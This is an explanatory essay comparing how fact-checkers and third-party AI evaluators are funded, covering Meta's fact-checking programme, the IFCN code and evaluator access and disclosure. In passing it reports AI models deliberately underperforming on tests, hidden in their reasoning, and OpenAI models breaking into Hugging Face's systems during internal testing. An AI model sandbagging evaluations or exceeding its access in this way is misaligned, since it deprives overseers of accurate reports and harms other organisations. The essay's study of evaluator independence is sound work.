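# Funding and independence of third-party AI evaluators: lessons from fact-checking

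## How fact-checkers and AI evaluators are paid, and what independence means

Fact-checkers test public statements against evidence and publish a verdict. They work for newspapers, news agencies and charities, and they check claims by politicians, campaigners and, increasingly since 2016, ordinary users of social media. In a typical case, during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Leave campaign claimed on its bus that the country sent the EU £350 million a week. Full Fact, a charity in London, checked the published accounts and found that a rebate was deducted before any money left the country. It put the payment nearer £250 million.

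Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence is newer than fact-checking. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the models or reviews the safety practices of a developer (a company that builds advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). OpenAI gave several outside groups early versions of GPT-5, its main model of 2025, to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions the Virology Capabilities Test as one of the tests. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risk, and consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. A high score is a warning that the model could help someone handle dangerous pathogens.

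Evaluators do other jobs too. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The nearest thing to fact-checking is what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call verification, meaning the confirmation of a specific claim. They report that evaluators do little of it so far, partly because developers' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. (Their co-authors include staff of several evaluators, so this is in part the field's description of itself.)

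Fact-checkers and AI evaluators both face conflicts of interest, which are ties that give them a reason to favour one verdict, whether or not they act on it. Fact-checkers have had a conspicuous one since 2016, when Facebook, now Meta, began paying them to rate posts on its platform.

### Where the money comes from

The most obvious source of funding is a contract with the party being judged. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that some decline. Meta's contracts with fact-checkers look similar, but most of the posts the fact-checkers rated came from Meta's users. Meta was therefore paying for verdicts on other people's statements, though it had its own interest in what circulated. A developer that hires an evaluator is paying for a verdict on its own product, which arguably makes the conflict of interest sharper.

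There is still a decent argument for charging developers. If evaluators work for nothing, donors end up paying for a rich company's quality control. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gives this reason for its fees in *We are committed to transparency*. The research group Epoch AI says in *Funders* that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

Governments also fund fact-checkers and AI evaluators. Agence France-Presse, a news agency with a large fact-checking operation, receives money from the French state. In AI, Brundage and colleagues put the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, at £66 million a year. A government does not have to run the tests itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by outside groups on grants, and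 by companies for themselves.

Philanthropy supports much of the rest, and a single donor can account for most of an organization's donations. Epoch AI lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $48 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in gifts whose size Epoch AI states.

Some organisations also sell to customers who neither make the assessments nor are the subject of them. Agence France-Presse sells news to other media, and Epoch AI has done work for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Such customers presumably want accurate information, although an investor with a large position in AI may also care what the public hears.

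Gifts in kind are easy to overlook. For years, Meta let fact-checkers use CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking how posts spread, for free. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Free use can be worth a lot, and one of the grants on Epoch AI's list is $600,000 for computing alone.

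These categories overlap. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force producing tests for the European Union's AI Office, so philanthropists were paying for a government's evaluations. The Decoder reported that AVERI's starting fund of $7.5 million came partly from employees of AI companies. Some philanthropists have also invested in AI developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as lead investor. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences are all on Epoch AI's list of donors. These investments do not make their grants Anthropic's money, but they show that a philanthropic funder can still have ties to a developer.

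### The ICML study of who funds evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is the broadest attempt to trace this money. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and matches each one to the organisation responsible for it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. The other 166 or so came from a small set of outside organisations that appear in more than one developer's cards, and some of these organisations take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

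The researchers also found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce, with the same philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly.

Funding that is more concentrated than chance would predict is unsurprising, because donors don't choose at random and funding probably clusters in most small specialised fields. The concentration does suggest that third-party evaluation is fragile, because much of it is affected at once if a few funders lose interest or share a blind spot about which dangers deserve testing. It doesn't show that any verdict was wrong. The 68% figure also needs care, because a percentage of evaluations counts a quick run of a standard test the same as a month of expert probing.

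The study's more serious limit is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, and an unnamed evaluator's funders cannot be traced. Confidential contracts are also missing from the public record, while charitable grants often appear on public lists. The study therefore probably understates the developers' share of the funding, by an unknown amount.

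### What a funder can influence

We can judge an evaluator's independence by asking what its funder, or whoever else holds the resources it needs, can change. The five things to check are which subjects the evaluator examines, what evidence is available, what the verdict says, what the public gets to read, and whether the work continues. This is more useful than defining independence as not taking money from the party under judgment, because somebody has to pay, and a party that pays nothing may still control something the evaluator needs.

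A developer that pays for evaluations can choose their subjects. If it pays for tests of whether its chatbot helps people make weapons, but never for a test of whether lonely users come to depend on it, every result may be accurate and the public still learns nothing about dependence. A developer can also restrict an evaluation without paying for it, by narrowing the scope, which is what the agreement allows the evaluator to examine. In August 2026, three researchers published a review through the evaluator METR of an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR accepts no money from developers, but MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

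A developer can also influence an evaluation by limiting the evidence the evaluator sees. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator two weeks with a chat window but withholds the model's written reasoning. The evaluator can then report honestly on everything it saw and still miss the main problem. OpenAI acknowledges that some cases of a model deliberately underperforming on a test may be visible only to someone who reads that reasoning. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get no more access to a developer's models, data, documents and staff than an ordinary user does.

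When people worry about funding, they usually worry that it will influence the verdict. For example, a fact-checker whose contract is up for renewal next month might rate a post "missing context" rather than "false" without anyone asking it to. The crudest form of influence is contingent payment, where the fee depends on the finding. OpenAI says that it never pays on those terms. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment should not depend on results but consider the rule insufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that the next contract, or the next model, will go to someone more agreeable.

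A funder can also control what is published without influencing the evaluator's verdict. For example, a developer might approve a report of a serious flaw only three months after the model goes on sale. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says this review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-minded groups have published after going through it, but the excerpts do not limit approval to those two grounds. Findings can also stay private when the evaluator is unpaid. AVERI took no compensation for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, but it delivered its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score reached the public.

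Short-term funding can leave later models untested. For example, a foundation might pay for a test of one model that the developer replaces ten weeks later. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Africa, concludes that project grants can produce good individual evaluations but are poorly suited to sustaining a permanent team that follows models through their updates. It calls for multi-year funding from governments and international bodies, and for renewable, multi-year permission from developers to test their models.

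A funder can use four of these levers without interfering in any verdict, so a promise that payment never depends on results is worth having but guards against only some of them.

### Bias and the appearance of bias

An evaluator with a conflict of interest may still judge fairly. It is actually biased if it would have reached or published a different finding had someone else been paying. The appearance of bias requires only that a reasonable reader who knew of the financial tie would have grounds for doubt. Outsiders can learn of the tie fairly easily but can rarely detect actual bias, because that would require several evaluators with different funders to judge the same thing on the same evidence.

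Bias produces wrong verdicts, and even the appearance of bias can make a correct verdict useless, because the people who most need to hear it do not believe it. Disclosing a payment lets readers take it into account but does not change the evaluator's incentive. Weakening that incentive requires changing who controls the payment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one such design, in which a separate administrator collects the money and pays evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, without seeing what they found.

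Financial auditors use a rougher safeguard. According to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI evaluator funded by developers' fees would probably struggle to meet this standard because there are so few leading developers. If it divided its work equally among six of them, it would get about 17% of its income from each.

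Even disclosure, the easier remedy, was rare until recently. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the testing, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.35 for access, and only 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. On the latter, three reports scored 1, all of them developers' own papers, and the other 17 scored 0, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A score of 0 isn't evidence of a conflict of interest, but it means readers can't tell from the report whether there was one. A newer standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators founded in December 2025, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

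### Public statements and private models

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators differ most in the evidence they use. Fact-checkers mostly check public statements against public records, so a reader who distrusts Full Fact's funders can repeat its calculations from the same records. A funder can still influence which claims get checked, but public evidence limits how biased a verdict can be before someone notices.

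An AI evaluator often needs things that only the developer has, such as a model before its release, a version without safeguards, the model's reasoning, or logs of how the company uses it internally. Outsiders do test released products, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that tests through external interfaces give limited scrutiny of risks arising inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were undergoing internal testing at the time. Readers usually can't repeat an evaluator's work either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI capabilities to a credence good, the economic term for something whose quality the buyer cannot directly assess. Readers who can't check an evaluation have to rely more on the evaluator's independence.

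Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. A fact-checker that loses its largest source of income may have to dismiss staff, but the remaining staff can still check speeches. An evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation cannot test the next model before release, however much money it has. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to soften or withhold findings that might lead developers to withdraw access. That pressure would also apply to evaluators that refuse developers' money.

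Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, a problem fact-checkers seldom have. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, and an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service reveals them to the developer. The Gemini test was an attempt to solve both problems. It ran AVERI's questions on Google's model inside a sealed section of a computer chip, encrypted so that neither side could see the other's material. This largely worked, but the parties could not inspect all of the code, and the hardware was in Google's cloud, with Google's services verifying that the seal was intact.

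## Meta's fact-checking programme: what it paid for and what it excluded

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, launched its Third-Party Fact-Checking programme in the United States in December 2016, a month after an election in which false stories had spread widely on the site. Independent fact-checkers decided which posts were false, and Facebook decided what to do about them. PolitiFact, a political fact-checking site, was one of the original partners. By December 2020, the programme had 80 partner organisations working in 60 languages (Full Fact, 2020). Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025.

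To join Meta's programme, an organisation had to be a signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which meant passing a review against the network's code of standards. The IFCN is based at the Poynter Institute, an American school for journalists. Meta later accepted certification by a European network as well.

### How a post got its rating

Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) describes the process as it ran outside the United States. Meta used software to look for posts that were likely to be false, based partly on user flags and disbelieving comments. Fact-checkers could choose from these posts or find their own. Meta sometimes showed a suspect post to fewer people before anyone had reviewed it. Posts in private groups did not qualify for fact-checking. At a 2024 conference covered by Poynter (2024), Ana Brakus of the fact-checking organisation Faktograf objected that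 some closed groups have tens of thousands of members.

The fact-checker then investigated the claim and rated the post. According to Press Gazette, the nine ratings available in 2019 included "false", "mixture" and "true", but also "opinion" and "not eligible". The fact-checker could therefore decide at that time that a post fell outside the programme. By the end of 2020 Facebook had cut the list to six ratings.

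Full Fact joined in January 2019 and promised to report publicly on the experience. In its first report, that July, it said that Facebook had no control over what Full Fact checked, what it wrote or which rating it gave. Each finished check went onto the platform automatically, without any Facebook employee seeing it first. On this point the fact-checkers had better terms than OpenAI's outside assessors, who need written approval before they publish.

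Once the rating was in, Meta took over. The consequences depended on the rating:

| Rating | Warning notice | Reach of the post | Use in advertisements | Counts towards "repeat offender" penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, Altered | Yes | Cut sharply | Rejected | Yes |
| Partly False | Yes | Cut somewhat | Rejected | No |
| Missing Context | Yes | Generally not cut | Rejected | No |
| Satire, True | No | Not cut | No restriction | No |

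Meta's software also looked for identical and nearly identical copies of a rated post and put the same notice on them. It generally did not add the notice to posts that made a similar claim in different words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. Meta reduced the reach of repeat offenders and temporarily barred them from advertising. In 2020 the threshold was two strikes within 90 days, according to an NBC News report carried by NBC Bay Area.

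### What Full Fact earned and why Snopes left

Full Fact's *Funding* states that the amount the charity is entitled to from Facebook depends on how much fact-checking it does under the programme. Facebook paid it £312,507 between July 2019 and November 2020, or about £18,000 a month. In 2025 the programme provided £342,712, or 11% of Full Fact's £3.05 million income. A separate Meta grant, for AI tools for African fact-checkers, brought the company's share to 13%.

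Full Fact is a borderline case under the financial auditors' threshold of 10% or 15%, but other partners far exceed it. The Portuguese fact-checker Polígrafo told Poynter that partnerships with platforms, including Meta, supplied 85% of its revenue in 2023, and the Indian organisation Factly put its figure at 70%.

Payment by volume rewards quantity whatever the verdict, so it isn't the kind of contingent payment that worries people most. But it gives a fact-checker short of money a reason to choose three quick hoaxes over one difficult claim about pension statistics. Full Fact says it prioritised claims that could do specific harm. Its early checks support this, covering the side effects of vaccines, whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and whether a tampon helps someone who has been stabbed.

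Facebook's payments did not always make up for the work involved. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, began working for Facebook in December 2016, at first unpaid, according to Engadget's *Snopes ends fact-checking partnership with Facebook*. It received $100,000 in 2017. Its contract lapsed at the end of December 2018, and it left in February 2019 after the two sides could not agree on a new one. Its head of operations, Vinny Green, told Daniel Funke of Poynter (2019) that staff had to enter every false post into Facebook's dashboard by hand, a heavy burden for an organisation with 16 employees. Green wanted a system that would let fact-checkers' software submit the results and would serve the rest of the web as well as Facebook.

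One Snopes employee complained that the site had turned from original reporting to picking up tips from readers and Facebook, and disagreements over the partnership contributed to two colleagues leaving. Green later wrote, in a post that Nieman Lab reproduced, that no amount of money would have fixed some of Snopes's concerns. Facebook said it respected Snopes's decision and would keep improving the programme.

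Green did not complain of interference with ratings, and said that leaving was no indictment of the programme as a whole. A Poynter survey two months earlier had found most partners happy with the programme, though most also wanted changes. The episode is better evidence of a less obvious problem: work for a funder can crowd out a small organisation's own.

### The exemption for politicians

Facebook did not let its fact-checking partners rate what politicians said. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, explained why in a September 2019 speech. He argued that a private company should not referee political debates, and that political speech is already the most scrutinised speech in a mature democracy with a free press (Clegg, 2019, *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*). The exemption covered politicians' advertisements as well as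 their ordinary posts. It did not cover material that fact-checkers had already debunked, so Facebook could demote a politician's post for sharing someone else's discredited video but not for making a new false claim.

Clegg's argument has some force against demoting politicians' posts, but much less against labelling them. Few people would want one company to decide which of a candidate's statements voters may easily see. A label, however, leaves voters free to judge for themselves, as Clegg said they should, and gives them more information to judge with. Meta evidently thinks that the two can be separated, because under its current guideline, *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, a post rated "Missing Context" gets a label and generally keeps its reach. The appeal to mature democracies is also an odd defence of a worldwide rule, because by the autumn of 2019 the programme operated in more than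 50 countries, some of which do not have a free press.

The wording of the rule changed several times. Partners had understood since 2016 that they should not fact-check politicians, but for almost three years Facebook did not define the term, and each fact-checker decided case by case. In late October 2019, the company quietly added a definition to a help page, as Cristina Tardáguila of the IFCN reported for Poynter (2019). The definition covered candidates, current office holders, "many of their cabinet appointees", and parties and their leaders. Facebook said it made the change because fact-checkers wanted clarity, but several of them had not heard about it.

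Some also disliked the definition itself, because in countries with short election campaigns it would exempt an incumbent for years but a challenger only for weeks. Eric Mugendi of the Kenyan fact-checker PesaCheck thought it focused too much on elections, when politicians can spread damaging falsehoods at any time. A person can also gain the exemption overnight. Donald Trump, out of office since January 2021, gained it when he announced another presidential campaign in November 2022 (Snopes, 2022).

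The current version replaces cabinet appointees with "senior appointees such as heads of government agencies". This seems to widen the exemption, or at least to make clear how wide it is. On a plain reading, it would exempt the head of a national health agency who made a false claim about vaccines.

The rule affected fact-checking almost immediately, during the British election campaign of December 2019. First Draft's *Thousands of misleading conservative ads side step scrutiny thanks to Facebook policy* examined Conservative Party advertisements from the first days of that month and found that nearly 90% used figures Full Fact had already challenged. Full Fact was Facebook's partner in Britain, but the rule prevented it from rating the advertisements.

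Facebook lost its last Dutch partner, the news site NU.nl, in November 2019. NU.nl had rated as unsubstantiated an advertisement in which the politician Esther de Lange said that non-Europeans owned 10% of Romania's farmland. According to Gizmodo Australia, Facebook intervened and said that politicians were off limits. DutchNews' *Nu.nl pulls out of Facebook fact checking service, citing policy toward politicians* (2019) quotes the site's editor, Gert-Jaap Hoekman, as calling this rule the most important reason for leaving. But Hoekman also mentioned that NU.nl had been working alone since Leiden University withdrew the year before, and that fake news had turned out not to be a major problem in the Netherlands.

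### What European partners did about the rule

Most partners stayed. The best evidence on how they coped is *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, July 2026). The Oxford researchers interviewed 20 fact-checkers in ten EU countries between April and July 2025, and also drew on 23 responses from EU fact-checkers to a wider survey.

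Many of the interviewees disagreed with the exemption. One called Meta's restrictions "entirely arbitrary" and said they left some of the most widespread misinformation unrated. Another observed that fact-checkers ended up rating users with few followers while a politician could spread disinformation without risking a penalty.

Interviewees said that they kept checking politicians and published the results on their own sites, where Meta's rule did not apply. Over 70% of the survey respondents who worked in Meta's programme said that their organisation checked politicians' statements often or very often. With so few respondents, the percentage means little by itself, and the researchers use it only as context for the interviews. The answers are also self-reported, and people who think of themselves as journalists, as nearly 80% of the EU respondents did, would not readily admit that they had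 stopped holding politicians to account. A count of published articles would be more convincing.

Some partners tried to change the rule, with modest results. One interviewee complained to Meta that in their country anyone could become exempt by running for a county council. Meta then allowed ratings of people who had never held office or whose party had never won a seat, at least until an election was called. Another interviewee said that the Meta staff they dealt with did not make the decisions and probably could not have changed anything.

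Gonzalez and colleagues raise the possibility that fact-checkers used Meta's money to subsidise their checks on politicians, which the programme excluded. Partners were still free to publish these checks on their own sites, but there the checks reached only people who visited. They lost the use of Facebook labels, the best way to reach people as they looked at the false post.

### From politicians' claims to viral rumours

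Fact-checking began mainly as a way to hold politicians to account. Over the past decade, much of the field has moved towards checking online rumours spread by little-known people, a change that researchers call the "debunking turn". Gonzalez and colleagues, summarising this research, link the change to the launch of Facebook's programme in 2016 and to similar schemes at other platforms. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* (2025), a scholarly commentary on Meta's withdrawal from American fact-checking, mentions a related debate over whether fact-checkers now put platforms' priorities first, and describes them as "de facto moderators" of the sites that pay them.

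The programme could plausibly have had this effect because it gave fact-checkers a steady supply of suspicious posts, paid them to check those posts, and excluded politicians. The complaint from Snopes's newsroom about tips from Facebook fits this explanation.

However, the timing alone does not show that Meta's money caused the shift. Online rumours became more important in those years, and the news organisations that had employed political reporters were shrinking. One interviewee in the Oxford study, whose organisation began by checking politicians, said that the war in Ukraine had prompted it to add social media stories to that work.

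The change was not necessarily for the worse. Full Fact said access to posts on Facebook and Instagram had made a significant difference to its work during the 2019 election and the Covid-19 pandemic. False stories about 5G had been a small part of its work before the pandemic and became a large one, at a time when people who believed them were setting fire to telephone masts. A fact-checker that ignored such rumours to concentrate on ministers' statistics would have missed something important. But it is troubling that a company with an interest in good relations with politicians helped to set the balance between checking online rumours and checking politicians' claims.

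### Ratings and penalties that Facebook reversed

The politician exemption was at least a published rule. Between 2019 and 2020, Facebook also intervened after fact-checkers had reached their verdicts, and in two cases the rating itself was removed.

Full Fact disclosed one of these in its second report, in December 2020. During the 2019 election, the Conservatives had edited footage of Keir Starmer, then a Labour spokesman, so that he seemed unable to answer a question about Brexit. Full Fact accepted that the party's own post was exempt, but it rated copies that other people had shared. Facebook told it to remove those ratings (Tobitt, 2020, *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video*). Full Fact was "surprised". The guidelines at the time protected politicians' direct, unedited speech, but the clip was neither direct nor unedited, and it didn't carry the party's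 branding. Full Fact left the article on its own site and deleted the line that gave the Facebook rating.

This is strong evidence because Full Fact was describing an instruction it had received from Facebook, which was still paying it. Facebook's published reply to the report praised the programme's growth but did not address the video. Full Fact blamed the problem on an ambiguous policy, which Facebook did not clarify until September 2020.

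The better-known case began in August 2019, when the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative newspaper, published an article claiming that climate models had greatly exaggerated global warming. Both writers belonged to the CO2 Coalition, a group that considers rising carbon dioxide emissions good for the planet. Five scientists reviewed the article for Science Feedback, one of Facebook's partners, which rated it false. According to Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers*, the article's central error was comparing actual warming with predictions that had assumed more pollution than occurred.

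On 10 September the Coalition complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the rating was censorship. Later that month Facebook removed it on the ground that the article was opinion. A Facebook spokeswoman confirmed the removal on background to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. It is less clear who arranged it. The Coalition said that a "conservative" employee had stepped in, according to *How CO2 boosters’ op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers* (Waldman, 2020), but the Coalition would not name the person. Facebook denied the Coalition's account without saying who had made the decision.

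Facebook's stated procedure was that publishers should take their disputes to the fact-checker, and a spokesman repeated this when Popular Information asked about the case. That doesn't explain why Facebook had decided this dispute itself. "Opinion" had been one of the ratings available to fact-checkers that summer, and Science Feedback had chosen "false". Facebook therefore replaced its partner's judgment with its own on a question the partner was supposed to answer. The decision also allowed the Coalition to advertise again, which it had been unable to do while the rating stood. The Coalition could still be fact-checked, however. In May 2020 climate scientists rated one of its videos false, and Facebook showed a warning to anyone who shared it.

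A third dispute was about penalties. In May 2020 PragerU, a conservative American media organisation, received two "false" ratings for posts about climate change, enough to make it a repeat offender. According to internal documents obtained by BuzzFeed News, a Facebook employee asked for a review, citing "partner sensitivity" and PragerU's spending on advertising. The labels stayed on the posts, but Facebook deleted the strikes from its records without telling the fact-checkers. NBC News reported from leaked material that Facebook had also spared Breitbart and several other conservative pages.

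The reporters suspected that Facebook feared political attacks or lost revenue. The documents make this plausible, since someone inside the company thought the advertising money was worth mentioning, but they don't show that the money decided the outcome. A Facebook manager also argued that PragerU's claims counted as opinion. PragerU said it knew of no help from inside Facebook and that its posts had reached fewer people after the ratings, though it could still advertise. Facebook did not answer detailed questions for BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Preferential Treatment Of US Conservatives Puts Its Fact-Checking Program In Danger*. It had earlier said that it deferred to fact-checkers on ratings but that it alone was responsible for its system of penalties.

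That answer is consistent with the PragerU case, in which the ratings survived. It is hard to square with the other two.

In August 2020 Facebook narrowed the opinion exemption so that fact-checkers could rate opinion pieces that were based on false information. Baybars Örsek, who then ran the IFCN, welcomed the change but pointed out that Facebook could still decide what counted as opinion and could still remove a strike without telling anyone.

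There is no public count of how often Facebook overruled its partners in those years. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites the closest available figures, which are later and cover only the EU. They come from a 2024 Meta report, which shows that Meta demoted about 13.9 million items following fact-checkers' ratings and reversed 1,849 of the demotions, or roughly one in 7,500. This suggests that reversals were rare, but it gives little indication of whether they favoured large advertisers or well-connected publishers. If they did, even a handful could matter a good deal.

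### How far Meta's influence reached

Of the five things a funder can influence, Meta most clearly controlled the choice of subjects. It had much less control over the evidence, most of which was public. The fact-checkers did, however, lack information about the effect of their own work. Firstpost's *Facebook fact checker says company must share more data to fight misinformation* reports that Eugene Kiely, the director of the American site FactCheck.org, told Reuters he "couldn't make heads or tails" of a report the company had sent. Facebook replied that partners received quarterly reports. Such poor data wouldn't bias a verdict, but it made it hard for anyone outside the company to tell whether the programme worked.

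Meta had only partial control over publication. Partners could publish what they liked on their own sites, and Full Fact criticised the company in two published reports while taking its money. But Meta could remove their labels on Facebook. Some fact-checkers also told Gonzalez and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements prevented them from describing their dealings with platforms, so the public record may make Meta look better than a full record would. Meta could also end the programme when it chose, and it did so in the United States.

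Partners consistently reported that Meta did not interfere with their verdicts before publication. Phil Chetwynd, global news director of Agence France-Presse, which was Facebook's largest partner, said in 2020 that the agency had felt no pressure over its ratings. According to EDMO Ireland's *TheJournal responds to Meta’s attack on US factcheckers* (2025), the Irish news site TheJournal said it controlled its own topics, choice of claims and conclusions. One interviewee in the Oxford study said they had sometimes rated people who might have counted as politicians, and that Meta had never asked them to take down a rating.

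These statements come from organisations that were taking Meta's money and had a reputation to protect. Even if the speakers were sincere, they could have been biased without noticing it. Another interviewee conceded that platform funding could influence everyday decisions and said their organisation tried to guard against it.

No study appears to have found that fact-checkers softened their verdicts in Meta's favour, but none seems to have tested this in a way that would settle the question. Gonzalez and colleagues asked how fact-checkers saw their role, not whether they softened their verdicts. A proper test would compare the ratings that Meta's partners and unpaid fact-checkers gave to the same claims, ideally including claims about Meta and posts by its big advertisers. Even if that test found no bias, it would not explain the Starmer and CO2 Coalition cases, in which the fact-checkers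 reached an unwelcome verdict and Facebook removed the label.

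## The IFCN Code of Principles: what disclosure and outside review achieved

The IFCN launched its code in September 2016, three months before Facebook's programme began. Thirty-five organisations signed immediately, and nobody vetted them. Facebook then made signing the code a minimum condition for its paid partners. In response, the network introduced an application and vetting process in January 2017 and made existing signatories go through it too, according to the IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2016).

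### What signatories promise

The IFCN's current code, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, has five principles, which assessors apply through 31 criteria. Signatories must hold everyone's claims to the same standard and take no position on the policies they check. They must identify their sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work, disclose who funds and runs them, publish their methods, and correct mistakes openly. The code excludes organisations if a state or party controls their editorial work, but it allows some that take state money.

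Signatories must choose claims to check mainly by their reach and importance, and they can be fair without checking each party equally often. According to Poynter, Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who led a revision of the code in 2019, told a conference that equal numbers of checks would create a false balance when one side makes more claims worth checking.

The code also makes signatories responsible for ensuring that funders have no influence over their conclusions. This commitment does not cover funders' influence over which claims are checked. Meta's exemption for politicians restricted only the claims its partners could rate, so a fact-checker could follow it without breaching the commitment.

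### How the IFCN enforces the code

An applicant must have published at least one fact-check a week for six months, or for a year in countries that already have five signatories. It pays the IFCN a fee, which was $200 in 2020, and an outside assessor then reviews the application. The assessor is typically a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant who knows the country. The IFCN paid $350 for each assessment that year, according to *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020). The assessor may ask for changes before making a recommendation. The IFCN's advisory board, most of whose members come from other signatories, then takes the final vote. Signatories originally had to repeat the process every year, but those with five successful renewals now do so every two years.

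The organisation under review doesn't hire its own assessor, which is one clear advantage over the usual arrangement in AI evaluation. But $350 for 31 criteria is about $11 per criterion, which can't buy much investigation. An assessor can confirm that a corrections policy exists and read some articles closely, but will have little time to find out how editors choose their subjects.

Most of the changes assessors request are modest. In *The Journal.ie* (2018), a published assessment of the Irish news site's fact-checking unit, Margot Susca found one section only partially compliant and approved that section after the site updated it. In 2020, assessors commonly asked applicants to fix faulty links, add missing details about staff, and make corrections policies easier to find. Applicants failed outright for more serious reasons, such as poor sourcing or ties to a government or political party.

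It is unclear how many applications fail. Orsek and Ozsoy count 117 applications up to mid-December 2020, of which the IFCN had accepted 81 and not yet decided 36. Those figures add up to 117, yet the report also mentions more than 15 rejections. Some rejected applicants may have reapplied and been waiting again, but the report does not explain the discrepancy.

Members of the public can also complain to the IFCN that a signatory has broken the code, though it does not hear appeals against individual fact-checks. Under its *Complaints Policy*, the IFCN can respond with anything from a private discussion of a minor lapse to a public statement, suspension or, for the worst violations, withdrawal of signatory status. An organisation that loses its status must wait two years before reapplying.

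Between April and December 2020, the IFCN recorded 167 complaints about 11 signatories and classed only 14 as legitimate, which meant that assessors should see them at the next renewal. The low proportion is not by itself evidence of weak oversight, because a single source had sent a large number of complaints about one signatory and many others were really objections to ratings on Facebook. The IFCN opened no official investigation that year, but it invited StopFake, a Ukrainian signatory, to reapply early because of concerns about its non-partisanship, and StopFake passed.

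### What a funding page tells a reader

The code requires an independent fact-checker to publish a page giving its legal form and "detailing each source of funding accounting for 5% or more of total revenue" for the previous financial year. A fact-checking unit inside a newspaper or broadcaster only has to make a statement on ownership, so readers may learn who owns the newspaper but not that Meta pays for some of the fact-checks.

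A compliant page lists the main funders, so readers can see when a fact-checker depends on a company it writes about. It can omit the terms of the funding, including what the funder excludes from the work, how the funder calculates payment and when the contract ends. It can also leave out smaller donors. At Full Fact's 2025 income of £3.05 million, a donor could give £150,000 and remain below the disclosure threshold.

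Lead Stories' *Financial Information & Funding Sources* is a reasonably good example of such a page. The fact-checker gives its total income, names who paid it, including minor advertising companies, and describes what they paid for. But for one year it says only that the "bulk" of its revenue came from work for Meta and TikTok-related work for ByteDance, so the reader can't tell whether Meta supplied a third of the money or nearly all of it.

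The IFCN can waive the disclosure rule where publishing funders' names would endanger people, and it did so for one applicant in 2020. This exception seems right, but it means readers know least about funding in some of the countries where governments put the most pressure on journalists.

The code also requires disclosure inside the fact-check itself. Signatories must tell readers about relevant interests of the sources they quote, and about their own commercial or other relationships, if these could reasonably seem to influence the result. This is probably more useful than a funding page, because readers see it while deciding whether to believe the verdict.

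### The Live Action complaint

The IFCN's 2019 inquiry into Science Feedback, whose rating of a climate article Facebook removed that same September, shows what can happen when such a disclosure is missing. On 30 August, Science Feedback's medical arm, Health Feedback, had published a check of a speech by Lila Rose, founder of the American anti-abortion group Live Action. Rose claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, because doctors can deliver the baby early instead.

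Lila Rose claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and Health Feedback rated the claim inaccurate. Science Feedback's *Lila Rose claim that “abortion is never medically necessary” is inaccurate* explains that some complications can threaten a woman's life long before the foetus could survive outside the womb, generally at about 24 weeks. Facebook put a link to the fact-check beside two Live Action videos and reduced the reach of the group's page for repeatedly sharing false news.

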